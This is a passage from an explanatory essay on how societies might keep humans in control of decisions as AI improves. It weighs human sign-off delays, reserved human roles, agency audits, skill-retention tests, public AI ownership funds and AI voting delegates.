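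Another argument for people keeping decisions is that relying on AI advice could erode shared knowledge, and this argument gets stronger as AI improves. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which good decisions require both general knowledge, which everybody shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who study a problem for their own benefit also add to general knowledge. If AI gives them accurate advice, they study less and general knowledge shrinks. According to the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but with very accurate AI the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain. This result is theoretical, and the loss would matter less if AI systems could add to general knowledge themselves, as they now do in mathematics.

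### Which decisions are worth keeping?

These arguments give people the most reason to keep decisions that depend on what they value, decisions that nobody can undo, and decisions about what machines may decide. The last kind matters most because it includes the power to take back the others. People have less reason to keep diagnosing engine faults, which is none of these, than to keep choosing whom to punish and how severely, which depends at least on what they value.

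Public opinion is roughly in line with this. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that explains the issues while they decide, and only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but they were mostly young and had all signed up for online research, so they don't represent the world's population.

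Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that only 26% of Americans surveyed would let AI even assist with parole decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the young voters who would give AI control of an army. People's answers evidently depend a good deal on who asks and how, so polls are a weak basis for deciding what to hand over.

### Twenty decisions, twenty signatures

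Keeping a decision also takes time. Suppose a port closes and a shipping company's AI system has to make 20 decisions to reroute the cargo, each of which depends on the one before. At one minute each, it finishes in 20 minutes. If each decision has to wait four hours for a manager's signature, the waiting adds 80 hours, or ten working days. The company would then take about 240 times as long as a rival whose AI system works at the same speed without signatures.

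The manager may spend only five minutes on each decision, or an hour and 40 minutes in total. The rest of the 80 hours is waiting time, and the company can cut most of it without giving up control. If somebody is always on duty and answers within five minutes, the whole job takes two hours. If the manager signs only the two decisions that would be hardest to undo, it takes a little over eight hours. The company could also let the system go ahead and give the manager four hours to reverse each step, but this works only if the step can still be undone by then.

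Whether a manager's signature is worth the wait depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose each wait costs the company $200, the system is wrong 1% of the time, and the manager catches half of its errors. The manager then catches an average of one error in every 200 decisions, so each error caught costs $40,000 in waiting. That is worth paying if a typical error sends a ship to the wrong continent, but not if it affects an insurance claim of a few hundred dollars.

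If the error rate falls to 0.1%, catching one error costs $400,000. As machines improve, catching errors will be enough to justify human review for fewer and fewer decisions. People who want to keep a decision for the sake of legitimacy or freedom can expect to pay more and more to do so.

### Reserving a place for people

Moon and Boudreaux, who model how AI gains influence in decision-making groups, recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in areas such as government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. On a five-member board, for example, four human seats would let people form a majority without AI votes even if one of them dissented. The organisation would have to pay these members, accept slower meetings, and forgo any better decisions that the machines would have made. It is also the party most likely to undermine the requirement, because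 it can fill the seats with obedient people.

Boudreaux told RAND that the two researchers are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. He suggests tracking how often people overrule AI recommendations, how much time they have, and how many kinds of decision AI covers. An audit like this might reveal that an all-human board simply obeys the AI, which counting its human members would not show.

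Courts have tested one such arrangement, in which a judge sees the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation but keeps the final say. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the score 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges' error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. The trial can't show how the score would have done without a judge. In another study, some judges beat the algorithm by making better use of details such as aggravating circumstances, while others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having an out-of-state address. A court could give judges with a good record of overruling the algorithm more freedom to do so.

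A stricter approach is to reserve certain roles for people by law. A California law that took effect in January 2025 bars health insurers from letting AI refuse care on medical grounds. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision and consider the patient's history. The doctors who signed Cigna's refusals reportedly did not see patients' histories. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, though therapists can still use AI for paperwork.

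Such laws make the service more expensive, and some people who can't afford a human therapist will go without one. In Illinois, patients may get around the law by describing the same problems to an ordinary chatbot at home. An insurer can get around such a law less visibly, by giving its doctors too little time to review each case.

Reserving roles for people also keeps some officials who can refuse a leader's orders, unlike the perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy that Lazar and Cuéllar warn of in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Engineers could instead build AI officials that refuse unethical orders, as Bentham's Bulldog would presumably prefer, but an AI that can refuse a tyrant can also refuse an elected government. Human officials can do this too, but they are many separate people, and a country has some experience of replacing them.

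### Staying able to take over

A right to take back control is of little use to people who can no longer do the work, so Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could return decisions to people. A tax office could switch off its AI system for a week each year and see how much the staff can do. If they process 1,500 returns instead of the usual 10,000, the office has 15% of the capacity it would need. The test would also show which kinds of return none of the staff understand.

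Periodically switching the system off may cost less than it sounds, because a fast system can clear the backlog in an afternoon once it is back on. Most of the cost is employing people who can do the work. A hundred expert assessors at $100,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is very little for a national tax office but a lot for a small insurer. The shutdowns would also give the assessors the regular practice that prevents the loss of skill Park and colleagues model.

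The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. A company whose system has worked for ten years has much less reason to keep its staff able to work without it, and its managers can easily schedule a test of those skills for a quiet week or cancel it when money is tight. Nobody would notice the skills were gone until the company needed them, so regulators would probably have to run the tests or at least turn up unannounced.

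### Owning the machines

If people lose their wages, they could keep some economic influence by owning part of the capital. A government could build a fund of shares in AI and computing companies and pay everyone an equal share of the returns. To pay each of about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year at a return of 4%, the fund would need $8.5 trillion. For comparison, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had a combined revenue of about $2 trillion in 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

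Alaska has tried a small version of this. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. An elected government therefore went back on the arrangement even though voters liked the dividend. Giving people shares would be harder to reverse, but many people would sell them, and the poorest would probably sell first. Neither dividends nor shares give people much say over what the machines do.

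### An AI delegate for everyone

Representatives have to guess what thousands of people want based on one vote every few years. AI Frontiers describes AI delegates that would each learn a person's views, ask when unsure, and advise that person how to vote or even cast the vote. Citizens could then settle hundreds of questions a year. In the most ambitious version, millions of delegates would form a legislature to debate and pass laws.

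An AI delegate could be cheap to run, since capable models keep getting cheaper. But its owner has to trust that it represents their views correctly, that nobody has hacked it, and that its maker hasn't biased it. The company that supplies the delegates is the most obvious party that might abuse this trust. If it tilted the advice that 100 million voters receive by one percentage point, it could move a million votes, and any one voter would find the change almost impossible to notice.

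Danaher doubts that even a loyal personal AI would restore people's understanding. In the chess teams of the early 2010s that paired a person with a computer, top players were sometimes at a disadvantage because they questioned the computer too often, and teams won by deferring to it. AI Frontiers raises the related concern that people might have fewer political views to represent if AI delegates did all the arguing, because people form those views by arguing with each other.

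AI delegates seem safer as advocates than as voters. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest that a delegate could help someone fight a lawsuit that a rich opponent had brought to silence them. The person being sued wants a definite result and can usually tell whether they got it.

### When does it help to bind everyone?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and other capital, along with how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They also want better forecasting and bargaining tools, to help people foresee changes and agree on how to respond. But they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people forgo under a limit, the stronger their incentive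 to get round it.

Suppose human review adds $3 to the cost of an insurance policy, which then sells for $100. An insurer that keeps its reviewers loses customers to a rival that has none and charges $97, and it may go out of business. If a law requires both to have reviewers, both charge $100 and neither loses customers to the other, but customers still pay the extra $3.

For this to work, the law must apply to everyone who competes for the same customers. A country can usually impose its rule on foreign insurers that want to sell there, but not on the foreign firms its exporters compete with abroad. A manufacturer that waits for signatures in Germany gets no protection when it bids for a contract in Brazil.

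The law must also make cheating unprofitable. If an insurer saves $3 million a year by having its reviewers sign without looking, and inspectors catch one such insurer in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $30 million. Inattentive reviewers are harder to detect than missing ones, so inspectors would need to plant errors for reviewers to catch or check how long each review took.

Rival countries have no common government that could fine them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections, but neither country had much reason to break it, since a president can give that order within minutes and no leader is eager to let a computer do it. Air defence is a much harder case. If machines can respond to a swarm of drones in two seconds and a person needs 20, each side would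 give up a real advantage by waiting for the person, and would have trouble checking that the other side was waiting too.
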